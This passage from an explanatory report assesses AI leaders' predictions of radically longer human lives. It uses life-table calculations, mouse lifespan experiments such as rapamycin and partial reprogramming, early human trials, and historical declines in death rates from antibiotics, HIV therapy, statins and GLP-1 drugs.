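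In Japan, by contrast, removing tuberculosis would add 0.01 years and removing COVID-19 about 0.1. Amodei expects AI to bring reliable prevention and treatment for nearly all natural infections, which could add many years of life in poor countries but would add almost none in rich ones.

### Why the gains don't add up

Curing only cancer would add 3.07 years to the life expectancy of Japanese men, curing only heart disease would add 1.36, and curing only stroke would add 0.64, for a total of 5.07. Curing all three together would add 5.84 years. The combined gain is larger because, if only cancer were cured, some of the men saved would die of heart disease or stroke instead, and curing all three prevents those deaths too. Demographers call this problem competing risks.

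The effect is small for three diseases but grows as more disappear. If ten diseases each caused a tenth of deaths at every age in the invented population, curing the first would add 1.1 years and curing the fifth would add 1.8. Curing the ninth would add 6.9 years, because it would by then cause half of the remaining deaths. The small gain from curing cancer today therefore understates what the same cure would add if most other diseases had already been cured. This helps the case for AI, whose advocates expect it to work on many diseases at once.

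### Amodei's list of cures

Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for decades, and argues that researchers would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. A fall of 2% a year for 100 years would leave about 13% of today's rate. In Japan, that would add roughly 2.6 years to men's life expectancy and 2.3 to women's. A 95% cut, the larger figure Amodei gives, would add about 2.9 and 2.5. If AI compressed the century of 2% annual declines into ten years, it would add about a quarter of a year to men's life expectancy each year, slightly below Olshansky's threshold for radical life extension.

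The 2024 table from Japan's health ministry (MHLW) names twelve diseases or groups of diseases, including cancer, heart disease, stroke, pneumonia, diabetes, COVID-19 and diseases of the liver, kidneys and lungs. Together they cause 62% of men's deaths and 52% of women's. Removing those shares of deaths at every age in the invented population would add 9.7 years to men's life expectancy and 7.4 to women's. The 2025 life expectancies reported by Jiji Press, 81.35 for men and 87.33 for women, would rise to about 91 and 95. This method slightly overestimates the gains. For cancer, heart disease and stroke together, it gives 6.1 years for men and 5.2 for women, compared with the ministry's 5.90 and 4.86.

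If all twelve cures arrived and reached everyone within a decade, men's life expectancy would rise by almost a year per year during that decade. It would then stop rising unless the remaining death rates also fell. This scenario is more optimistic than Amodei's essay, which predicts only "improved treatment" for heart disease and diabetes.

Amodei lists doubling the lifespan separately from these cures, which would add less than ten of the 65 years needed to raise life expectancy from 85 to 150.

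### Cutting every death rate at once

A better test of bolder claims is to cut all death rates by the same percentage, whatever the cause. Because this moves the whole mortality curve to later ages, the gain in the invented population is simple to calculate:

years added = 10 × ln(1 ÷ share of the death rate that remains).

| Cut in death rates at every age | Years added | Life expectancy | An 80-year-old would have today's risk at age |
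|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 92 | 73 |
| 90% | 23 | 108 | 57 |
| 95% | 30 | 115 | 50 |
| 99% | 46 | 131 | 34 |
| 99.85% | 65 | 150 | 15 |

Each halving of the remaining death rate adds another seven years. Preventing 95% of deaths at each age would raise life expectancy only to 115, because the remaining risk would still rise with age as steeply as before. Preventing 99% would add another 16 years, more than twice as much as the first halving.

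### When diseases share causes

Cause-deleted life tables assume that causes of death are independent, so a person saved from cancer is assigned only the average risk of dying from anything else. But many people who get lung cancer have smoked for decades, which also raises their risk of heart disease and stroke. For them, a cancer cure would add fewer years than the calculation implies.

The size of this error depends on how frail the survivors are. If the people saved from the disease that causes a quarter of all deaths in the invented population faced twice the normal risk of dying from other causes, each would gain 8.1 years rather than 11.5, and life expectancy would rise by 2.0 years instead of 2.9.

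*The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases* (2012) assumes that people saved from a disease are much frailer. It puts the gain from eliminating all cardiovascular disease at 2.87 years and says that patients saved from it are likely to die of something else "within a couple of years". As an average, a couple of years is probably too pessimistic. The Japanese figures imply 7 to 10 more years for each person saved from heart disease, and even if frailty cut this by a third, they would live well beyond a couple of years.

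Links between diseases can also make the calculated gain too small. In the Chinese study, removing diabetes would add only 0.24 years, but diabetes damages the heart and kidneys, and doctors may record the resulting deaths as heart or kidney disease. A real cure would prevent some of those deaths too. Removing a shared cause, such as smoking, reduces several diseases at once. *The Impact of 51 Risk Factors on Life Expectancy in Canada* estimates that removing smoking would add 2.45 years for Canadian men, nearly as much as a cancer cure would add in Japan. Removing all 51 risk factors would add 6.26 years for men and 5.05 for women.

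Another difficulty is that very old people often have several illnesses, but only one can be recorded as the underlying cause of death. In the Japanese tables, a newborn girl's chance of eventually dying of senility rose from 18.8% in 2021 to 21.7% in 2025, while her chance of dying of heart disease fell from 16.2% to 14.4%. Some of this shift may reflect changes in how doctors fill in death certificates rather than in what women die of. For a 90-year-old woman, the chance of dying of senility is a third. Estimates for heart disease at such ages are therefore less reliable than those for cancer, which doctors have usually diagnosed before the patient dies.

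These problems could easily change the estimate for a single disease by a third or more, but they could not raise the gain from curing cancer from three years to 30.

### What "all disease" would have to include

Besides his remark about the next decade, Hassabis has said that "one day maybe we can cure all disease", according to VentureBeat. Rough calculations with Japanese figures show that the number of years added depends considerably on whether "disease" includes senility and frailty.

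Suppose medicine cures every named disease, but people still die of senility, accidents and suicide. Suppose also that, before the cures, accidents and suicide make up 3% of the invented population's death rate at every age, and senility causes a third of deaths after 90, as it does among Japanese women. Life expectancy after the cures would be about 101 years. If senility instead caused about a fifth of deaths after 90, as it does among Japanese men, life expectancy would be about 104.

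If medicine ended senility too, only accidents, suicide and violence would remain as causes of death. Fatal accidents become much more common with age, so people might not live for the many centuries in Bostrom's scenario. In the MHLW figures for 2024, a Japanese man of 65 has a 3.0% chance of eventually dying in an accident, and a man of 90 has a 2.8% chance. Accidents' share of deaths barely changes, so the risk of a fatal accident must rise about as steeply as the risk of death in general. Traffic accounts for only a small part of this risk, and most of the rest comes from events such as falls and choking, which a younger body would more often survive.

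If curing diseases left only deaths from external causes, such as accidents, and these stayed at 3% of today's death rate at every age, life expectancy would be about 120. For it to reach 150, the death rate would have to drop to 0.15% of today's, so deaths from external causes would also have to fall by about 95%. Safer roads and homes would help, but a reduction that large among people over 90 would almost certainly require making them less frail.

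Deaths from injuries can also rise while medicine improves. *Contributions of injury deaths to changes in life expectancy and disparity* (Bairami, Hajizadeh and Kiadaliri, 2025) compares injury deaths in the G7 countries in 2001–03 and 2017–19. Changes in these deaths added 0.58 years to men's life expectancy in Japan but reduced it by 0.42 years in the United States, where a rise in deaths from accidental poisoning, mostly from drugs, outweighed the gains from safer transport.

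Defenders of the disease claims can reasonably reply that cancer, heart disease, stroke and dementia become common at the same ages because ageing makes the body vulnerable to all of them. Even *Aging is not a disease* (2026) calls ageing the primary driver of increased risk for a wide range of diseases. A medicine that kept people free of every age-related disease at 90, and still at 120, would have to control most of what people mean by ageing. Cause-deleted life tables can't put a limit on the years such a medicine would add, because they hold death rates from other causes fixed and the medicine would lower them all.

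The reply makes Hassabis's prediction compatible with very long lives but much harder to fulfil. "Curing all disease" must then mean stopping or repeatedly reversing the rise in vulnerability with age, including to falls and infections. Successfully treating particular cancers or heart conditions would be only weak evidence that this was close, since doctors can do so in patients who continue to age.

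### Delaying ageing or curing one disease

The table of proportional cuts implies that a treatment that delayed the whole rise in mortality by seven years would add as much to life expectancy as halving every death rate. Curing cancer in Japan would add as much as a delay of about three years.

Slowing ageing can add more years than curing a major disease, even when treatment begins at 60. In the invented population, removing a disease that causes a quarter of all deaths gives a 60-year-old 2.6 more years, while reducing the Gompertz slope by a fifth from age 60 gives 4.2.

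*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) estimates how much Americans would pay for longer and healthier lives, based on what people pay or accept for changes in their risk of death. It values slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy at $38 trillion for the whole US population, including future generations, and enough to add ten years at $367 trillion. Per person, it values a year gained through slower ageing at about $179,000 at birth, compared with $97,000 to $118,000 for a year gained without better health.

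Scott and colleagues also simulated metformin, a diabetes drug that may protect against several diseases of old age. Taking it from age 75 added 2.9 years to life expectancy at birth, and its estimated benefits often matched or exceeded those of eradicating cancer, dementia or cardiovascular disease. Because of competing risks, its effects on all the diseases together were worth much more than the sum of its effects on each one separately.

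The metformin result depends on very optimistic inputs, which come from a study of 41,204 older men with diabetes but are applied to everyone in the simulation. Five years of treatment reduces the incidence of cancer to 32% of its usual level, cardiovascular disease to 33% and dementia to 52%. A drug that cut cancer by two-thirds would be a major medical advance even if it had no effect on ageing. Scott and colleagues point out that metformin's effects still need confirmation in large trials, and that if it worked only a tenth as well in people without diabetes, its value would drop to about a tenth. The simulation is better evidence for the benefit of acting on many diseases at once than for the benefit of metformin.

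Other estimates give the same ranking but different amounts. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (2026) compares Scott's figures with an earlier model in which death rates rise 20% less steeply with age. That model values the benefit at $7.1 trillion over 50 years. In both, targeting ageing is worth far more than curing cancer or cardiovascular disease. *Is Life Extension Today a Faustian Bargain?* (2017) likewise argues that delayed ageing could be the most efficient form of disease prevention available this century. All these comparisons assume that a treatment can slow human ageing by a given amount, without estimating how likely that is.

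## What experiments on slowing or reversing ageing have shown

Nobody has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in people. In mice, the most effective pair of drugs lengthens the typical lifespan by 22% to 29%. The same percentage increase in people would raise life expectancy from 85 to between 104 and 110. That is about what another century of the historical trend would produce, and well short of 150.

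### Drugs that lengthen the lives of mice

Many mouse studies of ageing are unreliable. Researchers often use a single inbred strain, or compare treated mice with untreated ones that die unusually young, and few teams repeat the work. The US National Institute on Aging funds the Interventions Testing Program to avoid these problems. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* describes how laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas test each drug in parallel on male and female mice bred to be genetically diverse. They use enough mice to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, and they publish every result, including the failures.

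About a quarter of the 62 drugs tested have had positive effects, according to *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality*. Most of these drugs help only males, for unclear reasons. Canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, adds 14% to the median lifespan of males. It has no effect on the lifespan of females who take it throughout adult life, and it shortens the lives of those who start at 16 months.

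The best single drug for extending lifespan in mice is rapamycin, which doctors use to suppress the immune system after transplants. It blocks mTOR, a protein that helps cells match their growth to the food supply. At its most effective, it raised median lifespan by 26% in females and 23% in males. *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril* (Strong, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of rapamycin combined with acarbose, a diabetes drug that reduces the surge in blood sugar after meals. The untreated mice in Texas died unusually early that year, which exaggerated the combination's benefit, so the team also calculated the results without the Texas mice.

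The table gives these results and those from *Sex differences in pharmacological interventions and their effects on lifespan and healthspan* for a high dose of rapamycin started late in life. For the drug pair, "late survival" is the age by which 90% of the mice have died, a steadier measure than the age of the oldest mouse. For rapamycin alone, it is the figure the review lists as maximum lifespan.

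| Treatment and age at start | Median lifespan, females | Median lifespan, males | Late survival, females | Late survival, males |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin, 20 months | +15% | +11% | +12% | +9% |
| Rapamycin and acarbose, 9 months | +28% | +37% | +21% | +24% |
| The same, without Texas | +22% | +29% | +18% | +19% |
| Rapamycin and acarbose, 16 months | +12% | +14% | +15% | +18% |
| The same, without Texas | +10% | 0 | +14% | +17% |

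Amodei wrote that drugs already raise maximum lifespan in rats by 25% to 50%. The programme uses mice, and its best results for late survival were gains of just under 25%, except in the Texas mice, which exceeded 25% but had a short-lived comparison group. Outside the programme, *Mice Fed Rapamycin Have an Increase in Lifespan* reports that rapamycin raised maximum survival by 19% in females and 8% in males when treatment began at four months. Mice with mutations that disrupt growth hormone typically live 20% to 40% longer than normal, and one such strain, the Ames dwarf, lives more than 40% longer. Amodei's range therefore fits the best mutations better than the best drugs. Even a 50% gain would raise human life expectancy only from 85 to about 128.

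### Lower risk or slower ageing?

A drug can lengthen life by slowing ageing or by causing a one-time drop in the risk of death. To tell the two apart, researchers fit the Gompertz rule to the ages at which treated and untreated mice die. *Comparative idiosyncrasies in life extension by reduced mTOR signalling* explains that if the drug slows ageing, the slope, which measures how quickly the risk of death rises with age, should fall.

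*Rapamycin-mediated lifespan increase in mice is dose and sex dependent* reports that the highest dose lowered the starting level of the death-rate curve in both sexes, by a factor of 20 in females. The curve's slope stayed about the same in males and became steeper in females. This looks like a one-time drop in risk but, according to the paper, should be interpreted cautiously. Few mice die young, so in small groups the fitted curve can easily start too low and then rise too steeply to compensate.

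The age at which treatment starts also helps to distinguish slower ageing from a drop in the risk of death. Untreated mice in the programme typically live a little over two years. If rapamycin slowed ageing, the gain should be roughly proportional to the time spent on the drug, so mice that started at 20 months should gain less than half as much as those that started at 9. If it only lowered risk, the starting age should make little difference. Strong and colleagues note that both starting ages gave the same benefit at a moderate dose, which suggests a drop in risk. At the highest dose, late starters gained only about half as much as early starters, and so did late starters on the drug pair, which fits slower ageing better. In another experiment, three months of rapamycin at 20 months of age raised males' median lifespan by 11%, as much as treatment until death. That resembles a reset, but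 females showed no significant gain.

Genetic experiments offer little more evidence of slower ageing. *A Reassessment of Genes Modulating Aging in Mice* (de Magalhães, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) re-analysed 30 genetic changes that earlier studies had credited with lengthening life, and found evidence of a slower rise in death rates with age for only two. The method has limits, as *Measuring aging rates of mice subjected to caloric restriction and genetic disruption* (Koopman, van Heemst and colleagues, 2016) points out, and small experiments can easily miss a real change in how fast death rates rise.

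There is also direct evidence that rapamycin does more than prevent cancer. At 22 months, nine of ten age-related changes were less common in treated mice than in untreated mice. The difference was statistically significant for five of them, in the liver, adrenal glands, womb lining, heart and tendons. This evidence matters because about 80% of the programme's mice die of cancer, so a drug that only prevented cancer could greatly lengthen their lives.

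The distinction between lower risk and slower ageing matters for escape velocity. Suppose a drug raised life expectancy in the invented population by 20%, or 17 years, through a one-time drop in risk. An 80-year-old who took it would have the death rate of a 63-year-old, but by 97 would face the same risk as an untreated 80-year-old. To keep the risk from rising, researchers would have to find another equally effective drug every 17 years, and the drugs' benefits would have to add up in full. Combinations have had mixed results so far. Adding acarbose to rapamycin helped males but not females, and adding metformin gave no significant extra benefit.

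A drug that slowed the rise in death rates with age would make escape velocity easier to sustain. If it halved the Gompertz slope, other medical progress would have to lower death rates by only 5% a year, rather than 10%, to keep each person's risk of death constant.

On a graph of death rates, a single reset looks the same as a one-time drop. But doctors may be able to repeat a treatment that repairs damage when new damage builds up, whereas someone who already takes rapamycin every day can't start taking it again. De Grey's case for escape velocity depends on repeated repair, so an experiment that treated animals only once would not be enough to support it.

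### Monkeys and pet dogs

Scientists have known since 1935 that rodents live longer if they eat about 30% less than usual. Teams at the University of Wisconsin and the US National Institute on Aging tested this in rhesus monkeys between 1987 and 2017. The Wisconsin monkeys on restricted diets lived significantly longer than the control monkeys, but those at the institute did not. Both studies found some health benefits.

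Differences in the comparison groups probably explain much of the conflict. The normally fed monkeys were heavier in Wisconsin, so the restricted diet there may have helped mainly by preventing overeating. The teams also used different foods and had to decide whether to treat illnesses that doctors would treat in people. Because the effect on lifespan is still disputed, these studies don't show whether a restricted diet changes the slope of a primate's death-rate curve.

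People find calorie-restricted diets hard to follow. Volunteers in a two-year trial could not cut their food intake as much as researchers cut that of laboratory animals, but even modest restriction improved measures of heart health and metabolism.

Pet dogs may provide the next good evidence, since they share their owners' homes and receive much of the medical care that people do. Two safety trials of rapamycin in dogs, lasting ten weeks and six months, found no significant side effects. The shorter trial also found signs of better heart function and more activity. A larger trial, TRIAD, is now comparing rapamycin with a placebo, with lifespan as its main outcome. It has an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in lifespan, but results may be a few years away. In the invented population, a 9% gain would be nearly eight years, slightly more than the gain from halving every death rate.

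### Making old cells younger

Partial reprogramming is the closest existing approach to the rejuvenation that de Grey and Bostrom describe. Shinya Yamanaka found that switching on four genes returns an adult cell to an embryo-like state that can give rise to any type of cell. In partial reprogramming, researchers switch on some or all of these genes only briefly or in cycles, so that an old cell recovers youthful features but keeps its specialised function.

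The first evidence that cellular reprogramming could lengthen life came from mice with a mutation that causes premature ageing. The treatment raised their median lifespan from 18 weeks to 24. *Reprogramming* points out that these animals were highly abnormal, so the result may not apply to ordinary ageing.

In *Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes* (2024), Cano Macip, Hasan and colleagues tested partial reprogramming in normal male mice that were already 124 weeks old. They used viruses to deliver three of Yamanaka's genes, then put an antibiotic in the drinking water every other week to switch the genes on. After 124 weeks of age, treated mice lived a median of 18.5 weeks, compared with 8.9 for untreated mice, and were less frail.

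People who cite this experiment usually give the gain as a percentage. Ringel, Ringel and Caplan (2025), in *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, write that reprogramming extended the remaining life of old mice by more than 100%. That is correct, but total lifespan rose only 7%, from about 133 weeks to 142.5. The percentages differ because the mice had about a fifteenth of their lives left when treatment began, comparable to a person of about 90. In the invented population, resetting a 90-year-old's risk of death to that of a 77-year-old would have a similar effect, adding about seven years. The experiment can't show whether the treatment reset the mice's risk in a way doctors could repeat or lowered it only while the genes were active.

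The result also needs to be replicated, because Cano Macip and colleagues worked for a company developing the therapy, treated only males, and injected the comparison group with salt solution rather than an inactive virus. *Cognitive rejuvenation in old rats by hippocampal OSKM gene therapy* describes an experiment in which reprogramming improved the memory of middle-aged mice without lengthening their lives.

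The right dose seems to vary between organs. *Cell Reprogramming* reports that short treatment can help repair the heart, but longer treatment makes heart cells lose their specialised form and function. Cancer is the other main worry. *A Narrative Review* notes that several recent mouse studies found no increase in tumours and that leaving out the fourth gene, c-MYC, lowers the risk. But heavily sun-exposed skin often contains mutated cells that reprogram unusually easily, and nobody knows whether treatment would encourage them to spread.

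Another approach is to remove senescent cells, which no longer do their job but release signals that cause inflammation. Ringel and colleagues list this among the methods that have lengthened animals' lives. Because these cells keep appearing as people age, doctors would have to repeat the treatment. Even removing all of them would not prevent any part of the rise in death rates with age that has other causes.

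### De Grey's mouse target

For this reason, de Grey wants to repair several kinds of damage together. In 2004 he listed seven categories of molecular and cellular damage and proposed therapies to repair or work around each. He also set a test for the plan, "robust mouse rejuvenation", in which researchers would take mice of a long-lived strain that had reached two-thirds of their normal lifespan and treble the time they had left. He thought this very likely within ten years if funding reached perhaps $100 million a year, and expected the news to cause "pandemonium" as people realised they might benefit too.

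Mice that normally live 30 months have ten left at 20 months. To meet the target, they would have to live another 30, for a total lifespan of 50 months. Rapamycin is a fair comparison because the programme has tested it starting at 20 months. If it lengthened these mice's lives by the percentages in the table, they would live another 13 or 14 months. Reprogramming doubled remaining life, but only in mice that had already lived more than nine-tenths of their normal lifespan.

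The target amounts to a 67% increase in total lifespan from treatment that begins in later life. Twelve years after de Grey's date, the programme's best result, excluding the Texas mice, is 29%, in mice whose treatment began at nine months.

Even meeting the target would not demonstrate escape velocity, since a single round of treatment could be enough.

### Trials in people

Human testing of reprogramming began in 2026. Life Biosciences (2026), a Boston company, announced in January that US regulators had cleared a trial of its gene therapy ER-100, and it had treated the first patient by June. The trial covers two diseases that damage the optic nerve: glaucoma and a sudden loss of the nerve's blood supply. Doctors inject a virus carrying three of Yamanaka's genes into one eye. Patients then take the antibiotic doxycycline daily for eight weeks to switch the genes on.

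The first results, for three people with glaucoma, came in October. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that the treatment appeared safe and that two of the three had early signs of better vision. All three received the lowest dose and had no serious side effects by day 56, according to 凤凰网's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026). The eight weeks of doxycycline also end on day 56, so it is too early to know whether any improvement lasts after the genes switch off.

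The trial will include at most 18 people and mainly tests safety, with up to five years of follow-up. It could show that reprogramming helps damaged nerve cells in the eye, which would be important for people losing their sight, but it can't show an effect on lifespan. Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, quotes the company's chief scientist as saying that the company is not pursuing "whole-body rejuvenation" for now. The eye is a relatively safe place to start, because side effects there are less likely to be fatal than in some other organs. *Aging as Loss of Biological Self-Correction* concludes that there is still no clinical evidence for rejuvenating a whole person.

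The most developed plan for a human trial of ageing is TAME, which would test metformin. The trial would measure how long people stay free of several common diseases of old age, and US regulators have agreed to accept that outcome. After nearly a decade, its organisers have not raised the roughly $50 million it would cost. Metformin is cheap and out of patent, so drug companies have little reason to fund the trial.

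The animal evidence for metformin has also weakened. The Interventions Testing Program could not reproduce earlier reports that the drug lengthens mouse lives. In another experiment, female mice that started taking it at 20 months died sooner than untreated ones. Scott and colleagues simulated large benefits for metformin using data from diabetic patients, and these mouse results make it less likely that healthy people would gain as much. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* suggests that a trial planned today might choose a different diabetes drug, such as canagliflozin. Canagliflozin harmed older female mice, which would be a reason to study women and men separately.

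Rapamycin has stronger support in mice, and some people already take it in the hope of living longer. But almost all human trials aimed at ageing so far have been small studies of safety or exploratory measures. Ringel and colleagues mention the possibility that weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic work partly by slowing ageing, since they seem to help with more diseases than weight loss and lower blood sugar would explain. This is still a hypothesis, because a drug could also reduce many diseases by improving a risk factor they share.

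### What measures of biological age can miss

Testing a drug's effect on human lifespan takes decades, so researchers often use epigenetic clocks as a faster measure. These clocks estimate a person's age from methylation, chemical tags on DNA whose pattern changes with age. A 60-year-old whose tags look like those of a typical 50-year-old has a "biological age" of 50.

Such clocks can mislead because tags can change with age without causing anyone to die. Grey hair also predicts age quite well, but dyeing it doesn't lengthen life. A drug might alter the tags directly and leave the underlying damage in place. Cano Macip and colleagues also activated their three genes in skin cells from a 65-year-old man, and the clock showed a clear reversal of age. But scientists had altered that cell line to keep dividing indefinitely, so we can learn very little about survival from the result.

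Epigenetic age can also change in some tissues and not others. When normal mice underwent cycles of reprogramming for seven or ten months, their epigenetic age fell mainly in the skin and kidneys, with no apparent change in several other tissues. A person treated this way might seem younger in a skin test even if their heart were no younger than before.

Some researchers want to measure how fast an animal is ageing rather than how much it has already aged. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* lists 12 candidate measures, such as lower mTOR activity and higher levels of certain brain proteins, that differ between normal mice and at least ten kinds of long-lived mice. If these measures prove reliable, researchers could test a drug on young mice about four times faster than in a full lifespan study, at about a twentieth of the cost. However, most of the evidence comes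 from one laboratory.

Researchers trained a statistical model on more than a thousand substances in the blood of male mice, using four life-lengthening treatments at a time. It correctly predicted that a fifth treatment, left out of the training, would also lengthen life. But it also predicted longer lives for females given canagliflozin or 17α-estradiol. Those females had some of the blood changes of slow-ageing mice, but neither drug lengthens female lives. Before relying on such a measure in people, researchers would need to show that drugs that improve it also reduce deaths.

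### From mice to people

The best reason to expect similar gains in people is that animals share much of the biology of ageing. Genes that affect lifespan in yeast are nearly five times more likely than other genes to do so in worms, though more than a billion years of evolution separate yeast from worms. Many of the genes that regulate ageing in worms and flies also do so in mice. Rapamycin lengthens the lives of worms and mice, and in mice it works even when treatment starts late in life. If the same is true in people, those already in middle age could benefit.

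However, cancer kills most of the programme's mice and a much smaller share of people. To the extent that a drug works by preventing cancer, it would help people less, because curing cancer completely would add only about three years to human life expectancy. Monkeys are much closer to humans than mice are, but their results conflict.

De Grey is optimistic about repair but doubts that the gains from diet restriction scale up to humans. He argued in 2004 that it extends life by a smaller percentage in longer-lived species, and probably by not much more time than in shorter-lived ones. He reasoned that the response evolved because living longer on little food helps an animal survive a famine and breed afterwards, and famines last no longer for humans than for mice.

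Excluding the Texas site, mice on rapamycin and acarbose lived about seven months longer. An extra seven months would be trivial for a person, but the same percentage gains would add 19 to 25 years. De Grey thinks that drugs that mimic diet restriction have the same weakness and that repairing damage does not, so he favours repair.

Rapamycin may not fit his argument, because its effects on metabolism differ from those of eating less. In one worm experiment in *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species*, the drug raised maximum lifespan by 29%, to about 31 days. That is a gain of one week, whereas mice gain months. At least between worms and mice, the percentage gains are much more similar than the absolute gains, though the gain in another worm experiment was only 9%.

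TRIAD, the trial of rapamycin in dogs, could help to show whether the drug extends life by a similar number of months in different species or by a similar percentage. Mice that start rapamycin at 20 months old live three or four months longer, a gain of 11% to 15%. Three or four months would add 2% or 3% to the life of a dog that would otherwise live 12 years, and TRIAD would probably not detect a gain that small. The trial would have a good chance of detecting a gain of 11% to 15%, which for the same dog would be well over a year.

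## How quickly medical advances have lowered death rates

Reaching escape velocity would require all death rates together to fall by 10% a year. New treatments have sometimes cut deaths from a single disease faster than that, but those diseases caused only a small share of deaths. The overall American death rate fell by 1% to 2% a year for most of the twentieth century, according to NBER's *Why do Death Rates Decline?*, and it hardly fell between 1955 and 1965.

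### Antibiotics and vaccines

Antibiotics are among the most effective treatments in the history of medicine. *The future of antibiotics* dates their arrival to sulfanilamide in late 1936 and penicillin in 1942, 14 years after Alexander Fleming discovered it. By conservative estimates, antibiotics save about 25 of every 100 patients who catch pneumonia outside hospital, 60 of every 100 with an infection of the brain or its lining, and 75 of every 100 with an infected heart valve.

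National death rates fell within a few years of medical advances. Armstrong, Conn and Pinner (1999), in *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States*, found that the death rate from infectious diseases fell by 8.2% a year between 1938 and 1952, a total drop of about 70%. From 1900 to 1980, the rate fell from 797 to 36 per 100,000 people, which implies an average fall of 2.8% a year outside the 1938 to 1952 period.

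Deaths from infections were therefore falling well before doctors could cure them, as water, food and housing improved. *The Questionable Contribution of Medical Measures to the Decline of Mortality* questions whether the medical profession deserves the credit for the century's decline. This doubt is fair for the early decades, but the sudden acceleration after 1937 is hard to explain without the new drugs. If the slower trend had continued, deaths from infections would have fallen by about 33% between 1938 and 1952 rather than 70%.

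Infections that were likely bacterial caused about a third of all deaths in the United States and Britain in 1901 and only about 5% by 1990, according to *Small-Molecule Antibiotic Drug Development*. Even if infections had still caused a third of deaths in 1938, an 8.2% annual fall in those deaths would have lowered the overall death rate by only 2.7% a year. The effect shrank as infections became rarer.

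Vaccines have produced faster declines for longer. In China, measles deaths fell by 10.6% a year from 1986 to 2016, and deaths from encephalitis B, a mosquito-borne brain infection, fell by 12.5% a year, according to *Epidemiological characteristics and trends of notifiable infectious diseases in China*. At 10.6% a year, annual deaths fall by about 97% over thirty years. The first measles vaccine dates from 1963, so most of the work left by 1986 was getting it to children. Dysentery deaths fell faster, by 17.9% a year, without a vaccine in general use, so cleaner water and basic care can achieve as much. But heart disease and cancer kill far more people in China than all these infections combined.

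### HIV deaths halved in a year

Combination therapy for HIV produced the fastest decline in the death rate from a well-known cause. Doctors reported the first AIDS cases in June 1981, and therapies combining two or three types of antiretroviral drug arrived in 1996, according to *Utilization and spending trends for antiretroviral medications in the U.S. Medicaid program*. CDC's *AIDS FALLS FROM TOP TEN CAUSES OF DEATH* (1998) reports that the American death rate from HIV then fell by 47% from 1996 to 1997. Over the same year, death rates fell by 3.0% for heart disease, 1.8% for cancer and 1.9% for stroke, CDC figures show.

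The decline soon slowed. AIDS deaths fell another 20% in 1998, according to the CDC's *New data show continued decline in AIDS deaths* (1999). WUSF reports that the death rate fell by an average of more than 10% a year from 1995 to 2014. *Trends in HIV-related mortality by sex, race, age, and region* reports an average decline of 5.7% a year from 1999 to 2023, and of only 2.8% a year since 2019.

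CDC's *Trends in AIDS Incidence* attributes the first drop in AIDS deaths, in early 1996, mainly to antiretroviral drugs. Prevention probably also helped, because new AIDS cases had peaked in 1992, four years before combination therapy.

HIV killed 31,130 Americans in 1996 and 16,865 in 1997, according to California Healthline's *HIV/AIDS*. About 2.3 million Americans died of all causes in 1996, so this drop lowered the national death toll by about 0.6%. It mattered far more to young adults, since HIV had been the leading cause of death among people aged 25 to 44 in 1995.

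### Heart disease and statins

Heart disease is a better test because it kills so many people. American death rates from coronary heart disease peaked in the late 1960s. *Challenges of Ascertaining National Trends in the Incidence of Coronary Heart Disease* reports that these rates fell by 66% for men and 67% for women between 1980 and 2009, or about 3.7% a year.

Deaths from heart attacks have fallen faster. Around Oxford, England, the death rate fell 80% between 1981–83 and 2008–10, or about 5.8% a year, according to *Mortality from heart failure, acute myocardial infarction and other ischaemic heart disease*. The rate fell 8.2% a year for women aged 55 to 59, as fast as US death rates from infections fell in the 1940s, but 4.0% a year for men over 85. The slower figure matters more for life expectancy because most deaths in rich countries occur at high ages.

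Medical treatment and changes in risk factors have both reduced deaths from coronary heart disease. Waqas, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *CDC WONDER*, point to fewer heart attacks as risk factors changed, and better survival with drugs that prevent clots and procedures that quickly reopen blocked arteries. Earl Ford and colleagues estimated in 2007 that medical treatments explained 47% of the fall in American coronary deaths between 1980 and 2000, and that changes in risk factors, including less smoking, lower cholesterol and lower blood pressure, explained another 44%. Rising obesity and diabetes offset part of the gain.

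Statins, which lower cholesterol, took decades to reach most of the people they could help. The Japanese biochemist Akira Endo discovered the first one in 1973. US regulators approved the statin lovastatin in 1987, but coronary death rates had already been falling for about twenty years, so statins can't have started the decline. Clear proof that a statin saves lives came in 1994 from a Scandinavian trial of 4,444 people with heart disease. Over about five years, simvastatin cut deaths from all causes by 30% compared with a placebo. By 2012, about a quarter of Americans over 40 took a statin.

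Even this long decline has not been steady. According to *Trends and Racial‐Geographic Disparities in Coexisting Coronary Artery Disease*, deaths among Americans with both coronary disease and heart failure fell by 4% a year from 1999 to 2012, levelled off until 2018 and then rose for three years. They have since fallen by 3.7% a year.

### What GLP-1 drugs do to death rates

GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy), imitate a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. Researchers identified the hormone in the 1980s, and the first GLP-1 drug went on sale for diabetes in 2005. In 2016, a large trial showed for the first time fewer deaths among people taking one.

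The best current estimate, from *The long-term cardiovascular safety and efficacy of glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1) receptor agonists*, is that GLP-1 drugs reduce deaths from all causes by 13% (plausible range 6% to 19%) in people at high risk of heart disease. *GLP-1-Based Therapies for Cardiovascular Risk Reduction in Kazakhstan* cites a similar figure, 12%, from eight trials with 60,080 diabetic patients. The comparison is with a placebo, so changes in national habits can't explain the difference. The effect is less certain in patients with heart failure. *The Efficacy of Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Based Therapies in Heart Failure* puts the reduction at 9%, with a margin of error that includes no benefit.

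Most older diabetes drugs do worse. *Effect of Medications for Type 2 Diabetes on Cardiovascular Events and Mortality* finds no significant reduction in deaths with insulin, sulfonylureas or metformin, which the planned TAME trial would test.

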